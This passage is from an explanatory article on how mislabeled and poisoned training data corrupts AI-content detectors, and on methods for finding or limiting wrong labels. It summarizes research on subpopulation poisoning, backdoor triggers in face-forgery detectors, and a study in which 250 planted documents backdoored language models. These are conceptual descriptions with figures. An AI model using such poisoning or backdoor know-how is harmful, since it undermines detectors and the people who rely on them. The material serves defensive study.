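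Suppose a developer combined the 32,574 "human" training records with an equal number of correctly labeled machine texts. A quarter of all machine texts would then be mislabeled as human. If those were a random quarter, the formulas from the previous section give a highest possible score of 0.75, and a detector with a 50% threshold would flag a text only if it was at least 67% likely to be machine-written. It would miss some borderline cases but still get most texts right.

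The same error would ruin the threshold and the test. Suppose a third of the records labeled human are actually machine-written. If the developer used such records to set the threshold for a 1% false positive rate, the detector could catch at most 3% of machine texts like those. If the developer used them as a test set, a perfect detector would appear to misclassify a third of human texts.

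## Why can a few wrong labels of one kind do more harm than many random ones?

A detector learns from the labels on similar items, so the damage depends less on the share of wrong labels in the whole dataset than on the share among items of the same kind. Suppose a dataset of a million items includes 1,000 real phone videos of singers filmed from the front row, and 800 of them are labeled "synthetic". Those errors make up only 0.08% of all the labels, but 80% of the labels on those videos.

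If the same errors were scattered over all 500,000 real items, only one or two would fall in this format. When they are concentrated there, they outnumber the correct labels four to one. By the formula for noisy labels, a real clip in this format then scores about 0.8, however real it looks, so a detector that flags everything above 0.5 flags the whole format. On test data with the same mix and correct labels, accuracy falls by 0.1 percentage points, which hardly anyone would notice. But the false positive rate rises by 0.2 points, 20 times the 0.01% that some detector makers aim for.

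A stricter threshold may help, since a clip that scores 0.8 passes if the maker flags only items above 0.99. But many makers set the threshold just above the scores of nearly all the real items in a calibration set, which can be a fairly low threshold for a good detector. If the set contains no front-row singers, the threshold may well be below 0.8. If it contains them in proportion, the threshold must rise above nearly all their scores to keep false positives at 0.01%, so the detector misses more synthetic items of every kind.

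The opposite error, labeling synthetic clips as real, can do damage at a much lower share. If 2% of the synthetic clips in a format are labeled "real", the 0.98 ceiling from the noise calculations applies to the detector's scores for that format, and a detector with a threshold of 0.99 would miss all of its synthetic clips. Real networks don't estimate probabilities that precisely, so 2% is only a rough guide, but strict thresholds leave less room for these errors.

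Ordinary neural networks behave much as this arithmetic predicts. In *The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and CNN*, Drory, Avidan and colleagues (2018) changed 20% of the labels in a collection of handwritten digits. The trained network still recognized nearly 100% of new digits when the errors were scattered, but only about 80% when whole clusters of similar digits had the same wrong label. Their example of clustered errors is a person who sorts pictures into cats and dogs and marks every poodle as a cat. The network's output for a new image roughly matched the mix of labels on the most similar training images, and its answer was usually the most common label among them.

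### Attacks on one group of items

In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020), Jagielski, Severi and colleagues tested whether an attacker could exploit this. Their attacker can add items to the training set but can't see or change the existing ones, and has no access to the finished model. The attacker has a separate dataset of the same kind and enough computing power to train a similar model.

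The attack adds items from one group to the training set with a wrong label. The group can be people who share an age bracket and ethnicity, or pictures that a neural network treats as similar. The trained model then makes mistakes on ordinary members of the group, so nobody has to alter the inputs.

Jagielski and colleagues measured the poisoning rate relative to the size of the attacked group, not the whole dataset. They added half as many wrong examples as the group had honest ones, the same number, or twice as many. The table shows how many percentage points the error rate rose in large pretrained networks, averaged over the five groups where it rose most. The last column gives the rise outside the attacked group.

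| Task | One wrong per two honest | One per one | Two per one | Outside the group (one per one) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects in photos | 29.4 | 61.6 | 62.7 | 1.3 |
| Gender from photos of faces | 24.4 | 38.5 | 43.2 | 2.9 |
| Positive or negative film reviews | 3.5 | 12.9 | 30.3 | 0.5 |

At the middle rate, the attacks on faces used an average of 38 added pictures in a training set of 7,000. In the attacks on everyday objects, adding 126 pictures, about half a percent of the training set, raised the error on one group by 74 points.

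These are the worst cases among the groups tested, and an attacker who had to pick a group in advance would usually do less damage. Attacks did much more damage when the attacker knew what type of network the victim used. When Jagielski and colleagues used a different type to find the groups of everyday objects, the damage in the worst five fell from about 62 points to about 16.

Classifying film reviews is the closest task to a text detector's job, since the network reads a text and chooses between two classes. It was also the hardest to attack. Even with two wrong labels for every correct one, error in the worst five groups rose by only 30 points, whereas a strict majority vote would have misclassified nearly all of each group. The network had probably learned from the other reviews which words express approval, and it kept relying on them. A detector could be similarly resistant if the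 traces of a camera or a generator look the same in every format. In the example of the front-row singers, the detector might therefore flag many of the clips but not all of them.

The damage also depends on how much of the network the developer retrains. In the face task, retraining only the last layer of a pretrained network limited the damage at the middle rate to 13 points, compared with 38.5 for retraining the whole network. Jagielski and colleagues suggest that larger models may learn more rules that apply to a single group. If so, the flexibility that lets a modern detector handle many kinds of content also makes it easier to corrupt for one of them.

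An attack like this can harm a particular group of people. One of the models used census-style data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Its accuracy for Black women whose education ended with high school fell from 91.4% to 76.7% under the heaviest attack. A detector could fail in the same way for one group of writers, such as people who learned English late, while its average error rate barely changed.

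Jagielski and colleagues also prove a limit on defenses. If a dataset of n items consists of k groups and the learner decides about each group only from that group's labels, then some attack with at most n/k added items will probably change the result. With a million items in 1,000 groups, that is 1,000 items or fewer. The proof doesn't cover learners that apply what they learn from one group to another, as the network did with the film reviews. It also doesn't cover a developer who checks the model on a carefully labeled sample from each group, though the developer would have to know which groups to check.

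### Backdoors in face detectors

In a backdoor attack, the affected kind is any item that contains the trigger. Cao and Gong needed to mark only 5% of their training faces with a small chessboard pattern to make a deepfake detector classify every fake with that pattern as real. Three later studies tested triggers that people would be less likely to notice.

Liang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoned Forgery Face*, and Han, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Is It Possible to Backdoor Face Forgery Detection with Natural Triggers?*, attacked detectors of fake faces. Iwamatsu, Ito and Aoki (2025), in *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods*, attacked related systems that check whether there is a live person in front of a camera or only a photo or screen.

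| Study | What the attacker controls | Share poisoned | Success | Ordinary performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | Some real training videos, whose labels stay correct | 10% | Fakes with the trigger look more real than other fakes 80% to 99.7% of the time | AUC changes by between −1.2 and +0.1 points |
| Han and colleagues | Images added to the training data, with their labels | 2.78% | The detector passes 97% to 99% of fakes with the trigger | Accuracy falls from 99.99% to 99.84% at worst |
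| Iwamatsu and colleagues | Live faces in the training set, which the attacker replaces | 50% to 60% | 100% in the two best cases | Error goes from 12.7% to 19.1% in one case and from 2.6% to 2.0% in the other |

AUC is the chance that a detector gives a random fake face a higher score than a random real one, so guessing gives 50%. The first study's success figures use the same kind of comparison, and 50% there would mean that the trigger had no effect.

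Liang and colleagues tested three detectors. Two of them make their own fakes during training by blending real faces, and these two resisted older triggers fairly well. If a real face contains a trigger, the blended fake contains it too, so the trigger appears under both labels and the detector is unlikely to associate it with either. On one of these detectors, the best older trigger reached 68% and a simple patch reached 48%, no better than chance. A new trigger that blending distorts reached 85%. Every label in the poisoned data was correct, so checking labels would not have revealed this attack.

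Han and colleagues used ordinary facial features as triggers, such as an unusually broad smile or a very young face. Their attacker knew nothing about the detector and had no access to its original training data. The attacker generated faces with the feature and added them to the training data labeled "real", along with correctly labeled fakes that lacked it. Without those correct examples, the detector tended to classify all of the attacker's faces as real, with or without the feature. Correct labels on similar items therefore determine how broad a rule the detector learns.

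A feature works less well as a trigger when it is common. When the trigger was a less pronounced smile, the detector passed 86% of the marked fakes instead of 98%, which Han and colleagues attribute to the many ordinary generated faces that also smile. Adding a young face to the trigger raised the figure to 95%, because few faces in the data had both features. The test was easy in that the detector was almost perfect to begin with on fakes from two older generators, and the attacker's faces came from one of them.

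The spoofing attack needed far more poisoned data and still worked inconsistently. In other tests by Iwamatsu and colleagues, poisoning 60% or 80% of the data gave success rates of only 40% and 43%. They describe the error rate as almost unchanged in one of the two successful cases, but by their own figures it rose from 12.7% to 19.1%. Nobody could poison that much of a developer's dataset by posting pictures online unless the dataset was tiny.

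The faint trigger probably explains part of the difference. Iwamatsu and colleagues hid the features of a single spoofed picture inside live faces that look almost unchanged. Attacks that use a conspicuous mark need much less poisoned data, even against very simple models. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), poisoning 5% of a set of handwritten digits gave a 98.6% success rate against logistic regression, a method that only adds up weighted features, and left its accuracy on ordinary digits unchanged.

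Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, work out this trade-off for a simplified model. Let π be the share of poisoned examples and α the strength of the trigger, meaning how far it moves an item from its normal appearance. If the model can't adapt its internal features to the data, a successful attack needs

α proportional to 1/√π

so an attacker with a hundredth of the poisoned data needs a trigger ten times as strong. If the model does learn its own features, as most modern networks do, the requirement becomes

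α proportional to 1/π^(1/4)

and the trigger has to be only about three times as strong. Tests on small image collections also found that networks that learn features need a weaker trigger at every share. This fits the finding by Jagielski and colleagues that retraining a whole network makes it more vulnerable than retraining its last layer.

### Does the share or the number matter?

The face studies report the share of training data that was poisoned, but they didn't vary the size of the clean dataset while keeping the number of poisoned examples fixed. They therefore don't show whether an attacker would need ten times as many poisoned examples against a detector trained on ten times as much data.

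The number of poisoned documents needed to plant a backdoor in a language model seems to stay about the same as the training data grows. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, using far more text for the larger ones, up to 260 billion tokens. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. A hundred documents weren't enough, but 250 worked in models of every size, although they made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and only 0.00016% of the largest's.

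The number of poisoned examples also mattered most to the attack's success when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned models, that is, trained finished models further on a smaller dataset. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

The number of poisoned examples an attack needs isn't always 250. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 training runs on a four-billion-parameter language model, using a backdoor that makes the model issue a hidden command to another program. Here too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. The attack never succeeded with fewer than 750, even when they made up 49% of the data, and success became common at about 1,000.

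A likely reason is that the clean data did not contain the trigger. If a phrase appears only in poisoned documents, another billion ordinary documents give the model no evidence against the rule. Front-row singers are different because correctly labeled clips of the same kind contradict the wrong labels. If the million-item dataset grew tenfold and the correctly labeled singer clips grew with it, 800 wrong labels among 10,000 clips would give these clips a score of about 0.08 instead of 0.8. But if the 800 clips shared a mark that no correctly labeled real clip had, adding more data without the mark would change very little. The harm depends on the share of wrong labels among the items that have the feature, and on whether there are enough of those items for the model to learn the feature.

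There are several reasons not to apply the figure of 250 to detectors:

- A language model learns from every token it predicts. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, and each one included hundreds of tokens of gibberish. A mislabeled picture gives a detector a single wrong label, so a detector might need more examples.
- On the other hand, a detector has only two possible answers, and its developer usually trains it on the same data several times. Jagielski and colleagues did serious damage with a few dozen examples, though in small datasets. A detector might therefore need fewer.
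- The phrase in the language-model study was very rare in ordinary text. Most features of web videos, such as a caption style or a camera angle, also occur in correctly labeled items.
- The attacker has to get the examples into the data at all. Anthropic, an AI company that took part in the study, notes that access to the training data was already a bigger obstacle for attackers than the number of examples. No number of posts will reach a text detector whose maker writes its own synthetic examples and takes its human ones from before 2022.

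Further training on clean text can also weaken a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues tried this on some poisoned models, the attack slowly became less successful, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. A developer who regularly trains a detector on new, correctly labeled data might remove some backdoors without knowing about them, but this is untested.

### Jokes that work like an attack

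*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) includes a type of attack in which the attacker changes only the labels, and only on items that share a feature such as a keyword or topic. An online trend can cause the same kind of mislabeling without an attacker. When musicians post recordings of their concerts as AI videos, they create a set of unaltered items of one kind that all have the same wrong label.

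Whether a joke has this effect depends on what its clips share. A shared caption determines which clips a scraper collects and how it labels them, but a video detector normally receives only the clip, so it can't learn a rule about the caption. A shared format, such as a band on stage, and a shared watermark are both visible in the clip, but the watermark is usually much rarer than the format in other real videos.

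Developers can concentrate the wrong labels further by taking real and synthetic videos from different sources. Suppose a developer collects a million clips by their Veo hashtags, and 10,000 of them are real videos tagged as a joke, including 3,000 concert recordings. The developer then takes a million real videos from news organizations, which rarely show a whole song, so only 1,000 of these are concerts. The dataset now contains 4,000 real concert clips, and 75% of them are labeled "synthetic". These 3,000 mislabeled clips make up 0.15% of the dataset, so a random check of a few hundred labels would probably find none of them. If the developer had also collected 20,000 concert videos from before 2020, the share of real concert clips labeled "synthetic" would drop to 12.5%, and the detector would probably learn to recognize concerts as real.

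Jokes are a poor attack in other respects. People who are joking don't choose the format that a detector handles worst, and they soon move on to another joke. Popular clips also get copied, so 3,000 posts might contain only a few hundred different recordings. Removing the duplicates would reduce the number of wrong labels, while keeping them would mostly teach the detector to flag those recordings.

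### Real videos with a Sora logo

A pasted watermark comes closer to a backdoor. In a hypothetical example, pranksters put the Sora logo on 500 real videos, and a developer collects them along with 10,000 Sora clips. The developer labels all of them synthetic because of the logo or a hashtag, then adds 500,000 real videos without a logo. The number of Sora clips that show the logo could vary widely, since some lose it and others never had one.

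| Genuine clips that show the logo | All clips with the logo | Share of them that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10,500 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 1,500 | 33% |
| 100 | 600 | 83% |
| 0 | 500 | 100% |

In every row, all the clips with the logo are labeled "synthetic", so the detector can learn to flag anything with the logo. The rows differ in how often that rule is right. If the developer tests the detector on web data with the same kind of labels, the rule will look perfect even in the last row, where it is always wrong.

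In the first row, the pranks hardly matter. The 10,000 genuine clips are enough to teach the detector the rule, and it would flag a real video with a pasted logo even without the pranks. The main harm comes from correct labels. When a detector can rely on the logo, training puts less pressure on it to learn the generator's subtler traces, and it may miss Sora clips whose logo someone has cropped out.

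In the last row, the rule comes only from the pranks, and no other video contradicts it. The logo is also easy to see and always appears with the same label, so the conditions are good for a backdoor. But 500 videos are only about 0.1% of this dataset, a much smaller share than in any of the face studies, so it isn't clear that a detector would learn the rule. If it did, anyone could discredit genuine footage by adding the logo and pointing to the detector's result.

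In any of these cases, the pranks should have little effect on how the detector classifies real videos without a logo. Once the detector links the logo to the label "synthetic", the pranks cause almost no training loss, so they do little to make it link that label to anything else in the pictures. This changes if the developer crops out all logos before training, which is otherwise a sensible way to stop the detector from relying on them. The 500 pranks then become ordinary real videos with a wrong label. If they show many different things, they are scattered noise at a rate of 0.1% and will barely affect the detector. If most of them show politicians giving speeches, the detector could learn to flag real speeches.

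A developer could instead paste the logo on some real videos and label them real. The logo would appear under both labels, as the older triggers do in detectors that blend their own fakes, so the detector would have to rely on other evidence.

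## Can training methods find or cancel out wrong labels?

Pasting a logo on real videos works only if the developer already knows about the problem. Researchers have developed methods for training on data with unknown labeling errors. On standard image collections, the better ones find most scattered errors. But nearly all of them check a label by comparing it with the other labels, so they tend to fail when one kind of item is consistently mislabeled. Nobody seems to have tested them on a detector trained on mislabeled web data.

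### Correcting the loss

A developer who knows the error rates can correct for them during training. As shown earlier, if a share a of real items is labeled "synthetic" and a share b of synthetic items is labeled "real", a detector learns q = a + (1 − a − b)p instead of the true probability p. In loss correction, the model outputs p, and the program uses this formula to convert p to q before calculating the loss.

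Suppose a is 10%, b is 2%, and the model gives p = 0.01 to a real photograph mislabeled "synthetic". In ordinary training, the loss is −log 0.01, about 4.6, and the label pushes the score up with a strength of 0.99. With the correction, q is 0.109, the loss is 2.2 and the push drops to 0.08. A correct label on a similar photograph pushes about as hard as before. The false labels therefore no longer keep the score of real photographs at 0.10, and it can fall toward zero.

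The rates a and b are hard to find. *Noisy Label Processing for Classification* (2024), a survey, treats methods for estimating them as a separate family. One method uses the formula, under which an item that is certainly real should score a and one that is certainly synthetic should score 1 − b. A developer can therefore train an ordinary detector and estimate the rates from its most extreme scores. This assumes that the data contains such items and that the rates are the same for every item.

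A poor estimate of b can do harm at the strict settings detector makers prefer. If no synthetic text is mislabeled but the developer assumes that b is 2%, q can't rise above 0.98. Training then pushes p toward 1 for every text that is more than 98% likely to be synthetic, so a text with a 2% chance of being human-written gets about the same score as one with a 0.01% chance. A maker who wants one false alarm in 10,000 needs to tell these two texts apart.

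### Trusting what the network learns early

Networks usually learn the common pattern before they memorize exceptions, so a wrong label tends to have a large loss in the early passes. In the earlier example of 100 similar essays, ten of them mislabeled, the network first scores them all 0.1, which gives each mislabeled essay a loss of 2.3 and each of the others a loss of 0.1. Small-loss selection trains only on the items with the lowest losses.

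Co-teaching, a well-known version, trains two networks at once. In each small batch of data, each network selects the items on which its own loss is lowest, and the other network trains on them. Because the networks start from different random parameters, they make somewhat different mistakes, so one network's mistake is less likely to reinforce itself. The developer must choose what share of the items to keep, which requires a rough idea of how many labels are wrong.

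DivideMix doesn't need that number in advance. It fits two overlapping bell curves to the losses, one for items that are probably labeled correctly and one for the rest. It keeps the rest but replaces their labels with the networks' predictions. Here too, each of two networks sorts the data for the other.

Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) show in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* that timing matters a great deal. They fine-tuned a pretrained network on small pictures of ten kinds of objects, varied the share of wrong labels, and counted how often the network's prediction disagreed with the label.

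| Labels that were wrong | Disagreement after 2 passes | Disagreement after 40 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 8.3% | 9.1% | 0.0% |
| 16.5% | 17.7% | 0.1% |
| 39.4% | 39.5% | 0.6% |
| 58.4% | 61.0% | 1.9% |

After two passes through the training data, the network's disagreements with the labels gave a good estimate of how many were wrong. After 40 passes, it had memorized nearly all the wrong labels, and the data looked clean. A developer who uses a finished detector to check its own training set could therefore wrongly conclude that the labels are correct.

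Li, Fan and colleagues also propose a check that works on a finished network. For each training item, they calculate how strongly its label pushes on each of the network's parameters, then divide by the total. Memorizing a label weakens the push, but the pattern of which parameters it acts on can still be detected. They then give the item a different label and see whether its pattern fits better with the items of that class. After 40 passes, the number of labels this check flagged was 54% to 96% of the number that were wrong, and nearly all the flagged labels were wrong.

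It missed many wrong labels that confused similar classes. In a collection with 100 kinds of objects, it found 54% of the wrong labels that confused unrelated kinds but only 28% of those that confused related ones. Real and synthetic photographs of the same scene are very similar, so wrong labels in a detector's training data are probably among the harder ones to find.

Small-loss methods are also sensitive to how they measure the loss. Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, compared many ways of scoring suspicious labels and found that none was best in every case. The most reliable one averaged the network's predictions over all passes through the training data, whereas Co-teaching uses the loss at a single point in training. Averaging keeps some evidence from before the network memorized the wrong labels. In their comparison, each method flagged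 as many labels as were actually wrong, a number a detector maker wouldn't know.

### Checking labels with a model that hasn't seen them

Confident learning avoids the memorization problem by scoring each item with a model that never trained on it:

1. Split the data into parts, for example four. Train a model on three of them and use it to score the fourth, and repeat until every item has a score.
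2. Average the scores of all items labeled "synthetic". An item counts as confidently synthetic if it scores at least that average.
3. Do the same for the items labeled "real", using one minus the score. An item counts as confidently real if it reaches that average.
4. List every item whose label contradicts its confident class.

Suppose six items are labeled "synthetic" and score 0.97, 0.92, 0.88, 0.81, 0.55 and 0.07, an average of 0.70. Another eight are labeled "real" and score 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.30, 0.74 and 0.90, an average of 0.28. Items that score 0.70 or above then count as confidently synthetic, and items that score 0.28 or below count as confidently real.

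| | Confidently synthetic | Confidently real | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled "synthetic" | 4 | **1** | 1 |
| Labeled "real" | **2** | 5 | 1 |

The three suspects, in bold, have scores of 0.07, 0.74 and 0.90. The method estimates the total number of errors by assuming that the "neither" items contain errors at the same rate as the rest of their row. That gives 6 × 1/5 = 1.2 wrong labels in the top row and 8 × 2/7 ≈ 2.3 in the bottom row. Using class averages instead of a fixed threshold of 0.5 helps when a model is generally less sure about one class than the other.

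Li, Fan and colleagues ran confident learning on 11 image datasets with wrong labels. On average, it listed 93% as many labels as there were errors, and 85% of the listed labels were wrong, so it must have found about four fifths of the errors. It required four extra training runs. On a clean dataset with 100 kinds of objects, it still listed 4.6% of the labels, and these would mostly have been difficult items with correct labels.

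Other tests were less favorable. *An Empirical Study of Automated Mislabel Detection in Real World Vision Datasets* (Srikanth, Irvin and colleagues, 2023) scored the method by F1, which combines the share of flagged labels that are wrong with the share of wrong labels that are flagged (1 is perfect). The method scored between 0.77 and 0.96 with ten classes and between 0.58 and 0.75 with 100. *Adaptive Label Error Detection* (2026), a study of medical images, reports that confident learning missed many wrong labels, especially when the errors had already damaged the model.

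The DetectRL records show how this can happen. In the earlier example, a quarter of all machine texts carry the label "human", so an ideal detector scores machine text at about 0.75. The cutoff, which is the average score of the texts labeled "synthetic", is also about 0.75. The mislabeled texts therefore score close to the cutoff, and small errors in the scores determine which of them are flagged. Comparing the records with their originals, as Shill and Nandi did, avoids this problem.

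### Relabeling an item to match its neighbors

If similar items usually belong to the same class, a label that differs from those around it is suspicious. In 2018, Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu turned this into a defense in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*. For each training item, their program does the following:

1. Find the k most similar other items.
2. Find the most common label among them and the share that have it.
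3. If that share reaches a chosen minimum, at least half, give the item this label.

They tested it against their own label-flipping attack, described earlier. With 20% of the labels flipped, the defense kept the error about as low as on clean data for breast cancer records and spam, and only slightly higher for handwritten digits. Without an attack, the defense did a little harm, probably because it changed some correct labels.

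These tests were very small. Each used a simple linear classifier, 100 training items and another 100 items that the attacker couldn't alter, which Paudice and colleagues used to choose k. The attack is also easier to defend against because the most harmful flips tend to be on items deep inside one class, where all the neighbors have the correct label. Paudice and colleagues leave attacks in which the wrong labels support each other to future work.

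The idea works at a much larger scale. In *Neural Relation Graph*, Kim, Yun and Song (2023) use a trained network to measure how similar the items in a dataset are. They then split the dataset into a large group and a small group so that the labels of similar items conflict as much as possible between the two. Items in the small group are suspected of having wrong labels. Once the network had processed the 1.2 million images of a standard collection, the search took about 400 seconds on one graphics card, so computing time is no obstacle for a detector maker. However, the method assumes that wrong labels are a small minority.

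### A thousand concert clips

That assumption fails for the front-row concert videos from the previous section, because 800 of the 1,000 real clips are labeled "synthetic". We assume that the detector scores such clips at 0.8, as before, and that they resemble each other more than they resemble anything else.

| Method | What happens to the 1,000 clips |
|---|---|
| Loss correction with the average error rate (0.16%) | The score stays at about 0.80 |
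| Small-loss selection | The false labels have a loss of 0.22 and stay; the correct ones have a loss of 1.61 and are the first to go |
| Confident learning | If items labeled "synthetic" score 0.95 on average, it lists none of the clips; if they average 0.75, it lists the 200 correct labels |
| Relabeling by the 11 nearest neighbors | About 198 of the 200 correct labels become false, and about 9 of the 800 false ones become correct |

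If only 100 of the clips had false labels, the last method would repair nearly all of them. With 800 false labels, three of the four methods can make things worse because they treat the correct labels as the errors.

Backdoors cause similar trouble, because a simple pattern that always comes with the same label, like the chessboard on the faces, is easy to learn early. Some defenses look for a small group of items that a network processes in an unusual way. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) tested two of these defenses, and a program that scans for known security flaws, on models that write code. None of the three reliably found poisoned examples that paired an ordinary request with working but insecure code and contained no trigger. Ordinary concert videos with a false label have no trigger either.

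### When a detector cleans its own training data

A developer can do damage by letting the current detector decide which new labels to trust, even when few of the labels are wrong. Suppose the developer collects 5,000 pictures from a forum devoted to a new image generator, and 100 of them are real photographs posted as a joke. The current detector recognizes only 30% of the new generator's pictures and identifies all 100 photographs as real.

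If the developer drops every picture that the detector classifies as real, this removes 3,530 pictures, 3,430 of which had the correct label. The remaining 1,470 have no wrong labels, but they are nearly useless for training because the detector could already recognize them. Changing the labels of the 3,530 pictures to "real" would be much worse, because it would make 3,430 correct labels wrong.

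Different cleaning methods can also disagree widely about which labels are wrong. *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026) tested three of them on a two-class task, predicting which apps Google would remove from its store. Together they flagged 392,954 of about 870,000 apps, but all three agreed on only 7,598. Flipping those labels didn't improve the classifier, whose AUC went from 0.7941 to 0.7935 in a test with 100,000 training apps. An earlier version of the experiment showed a small gain, which disappeared once the researchers fixed a leak between their training and validation data.

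Removing examples suspected of being mislabeled helps in some cases. Li, Fan and colleagues raised accuracy by 11.5 points on average by retraining without the flagged examples, but their datasets had known errors, usually many. Srikanth and colleagues found the largest gains when 30% to 40% of the labels were wrong. If only 1% or so of the labels are wrong, as might happen with joke posts, removal has much less room to improve accuracy and can discard the hardest examples.

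### A vote with a guarantee

Partition voting doesn't try to find the wrong labels. It limits how much any one of them can do:

1. Sort the training items into separate slices, using only the content of each item, so that changing a label can't move anything to a different slice.
2. Train one model on each slice, with a procedure that always gives the same result for the same data.
3. Let all the models classify a new item and take the majority verdict.

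Each training item affects only one model, so each flipped label can change at most one vote. Suppose 200 out of 250 models classify a picture as real. If an attacker flips 74 labels, at most 74 models switch sides, which leaves 126 votes against 124. Flipping 75 could tie the vote. So an attacker who flips fewer than 75 labels can't change this verdict, whichever labels they choose and however much they know.

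In a dataset of a million items, a limit of 75 wrong labels is 0.0075%. Nineteen tweets with four mislabeled photos each would add 76 wrong labels and exceed it. About 8% of the pictures labeled "synthetic" in the fact-check collection were mislabeled without any attacker.

Using more models lets the vote withstand more flipped labels, but each model trains on less data and is weaker. Even a unanimous vote is only guaranteed to hold if the number of flips is less than half the number of models. To withstand 10,000 flips, or 1% of the dataset, a developer would need more than 20,000 models, each trained on fewer than 50 items. That is too little data to train a useful detector unless each model starts from a pretrained network that has already learned most of what it needs.

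The guarantee is pessimistic because it assumes that a single false label is enough to change the vote of a model trained on 4,000 items. Even if scattered errors far exceeded the limit, most verdicts would probably stay the same. The effect of concentrated errors is less certain. Each of the 250 slices would contain about four of the 1,000 concert clips, usually with three mislabeled. If four clips are enough for a model to learn something about the format, most of the models will make the same mistake and the vote won't correct it. If they aren't, the models will rely on more general traces of cameras and generators, and the vote may well be right.

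A developer who scrapes social media could make the guarantee more useful by assigning slices by account instead of by picture. Each account's posts would then affect only one model. The person with 2,000 tweets would control one vote out of 250, and an attacker would need about 75 accounts to threaten a 200-to-50 verdict.

A strict threshold protects better against false flags than against missed synthetic pictures. Suppose the detector flags a picture only when at least 240 of the 250 models call it synthetic. An attacker must then change 190 votes to get a real picture with 50 synthetic votes flagged, but only six to let a synthetic picture with 245 such votes escape.

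### Hard-negative mining collects the errors

Detector makers often do the opposite of small-loss selection. Instead of discarding the items their detector gets most wrong, they look for them and train on them. Pangram's technical report describes how this works for text:

1. Train a first model on about 40,000 examples from each domain, such as reviews or news. Human texts and their synthetic mirrors each make up half.
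2. Run the model on the whole pool of human texts and collect up to 10,000 per domain that it wrongly calls synthetic.
3. Have language models write a synthetic mirror of each one.
4. Add both sets to the training data and train again.
5. Repeat as long as the new model is better than the last.

Emi and Spero turned to mining because extra random examples had stopped helping. Most texts were so easy that the model had nothing left to learn from them, and it couldn't get above 98% accuracy even with a million examples. Mining reduced the false positive rate from 2.29% to 0.02% on about four million held-out human texts, and from 5.34% to 0.05% on Wikipedia articles. The rate on email fell from 6.6% to zero even though the developers had kept email out of the training data, so the improvement extended beyond the texts the model was trained on.

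The method treats every text labeled "human" as human-written. If the detector flags a machine-written text in the pool, the method therefore counts it as a false positive, and a better detector will pick out such texts more reliably. The table shows what share of the mined texts would be machine-written, assuming that the detector catches 95% of machine texts and that none of them have been mined before.

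| Machine-written share of the "human" pool | Mined texts that are wrong, at a false positive rate of 2.29% | At a false positive rate of 0.02% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.4% | 32% |
| 0.1% | 4% | 83% |
| 1% | 30% | 98% |

In the early rounds, the errors hardly matter. In later rounds, once the detector is accurate, one machine-written text in a thousand is enough to make most of the newly mined "human" texts machine-written. Each of these machine-written texts also gets a mirror labeled "synthetic", so the detector sees two similar machine-written texts with opposite labels. Training on such pairs would teach it to let machine-written text through.

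The usual check on held-out texts might not reveal this. If those texts come from the same contaminated pool, a detector that learns to classify the mislabeled machine-written ones as human will seem to make fewer false accusations, so the procedure will count it as an improvement.

Pangram relies on a 2021 cutoff to keep machine-written texts out of its human data. Its measured false positive rate of 0.02% also suggests that the human pool was clean. If one in a thousand held-out "human" texts had been machine-written, a detector that caught 95% of them would have flagged at least 0.095% of the pool, unless mining had already trained it to label such texts as human.

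Small-loss selection treats a high-loss text as probably mislabeled, while hard-negative mining treats it as a useful training example. A high loss on a text labeled "human" means either that a person wrote something unusual or that the label is wrong, and the loss doesn't show which. Reading the text doesn't settle it either, since Wu and colleagues cite a study in which people identified text by GPT-3, a model from 2020, no better than chance. A date before AI text generators were available would settle it, as would a reliable record of where the text came from. A maker who wants to mine recent human writing therefore needs evidence of authorship for the texts that the detector flags as AI-generated.

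### What a small trusted set can do

Information from outside the dataset can help where comparisons within it fail. In *Noisy Label Refinement with Semantically Reliable Synthetic Images* (2025), Li, Mao and Matsui tested this on pictures of ordinary objects. They used an image generator to make 100 pictures of each class, such as dogs, so they knew the correct label for each. They then trained a network on a dataset with some wrong labels and used it to measure how closely each picture in that dataset resembled the generated ones. If the resemblance and the network's prediction together pointed strongly enough to one class, they gave the picture that label.

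When 70% of the labels were wrong, mostly through swaps between classes that look alike, ordinary training reached 40% accuracy on ten classes. Two specialized methods for noisy labels did about the same, at 39% and 42%. Relabeling with the trusted pictures raised the better of the two to 72%. When only 35% of the labels were wrong, that method reached 96.9% on its own, and the trusted pictures added almost nothing.

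A model that was not trained on the dataset's labels can play a similar role. Srikanth and colleagues checked each label directly with a network that matches pictures to captions. This method was worse than most others when few labels were wrong, but clearly the best when 60% were. For text, a training-free detector such as Binoculars could check web labels in the same way, although its own errors, such as those on text with swapped letters, would carry over to the cleaned data.

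A detector maker can generate trusted synthetic examples and take trusted real ones from before the generators existed. Covering the right kinds of content is harder. In the dataset with 1,000 front-row concert clips among 500,000 real items, a random trusted sample of 1,000 real items would include only about two such clips, too few to notice a problem. Twenty deliberately chosen old concert videos would be enough. If the detector flagged 16 of them as synthetic, the maker would know something was wrong with that format.

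Repairing the problem by adding trusted clips to the training data takes many more clips than finding it does. With 800 false labels among 1,000 clips, the maker would need more than 600 new, correctly labeled clips to bring the share of false labels below half, and 7,000 to bring it down to 10%. It is easier to use the small trusted set to find the bad format and then drop all the web labels for that format.

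A trusted set of this size is also too small for choosing a strict threshold. By the counting rule described at the start, a target of one false positive in 10,000 requires at least 10,000 real texts, because with fewer, even one text above the threshold would exceed the target.

### Tests on detectors

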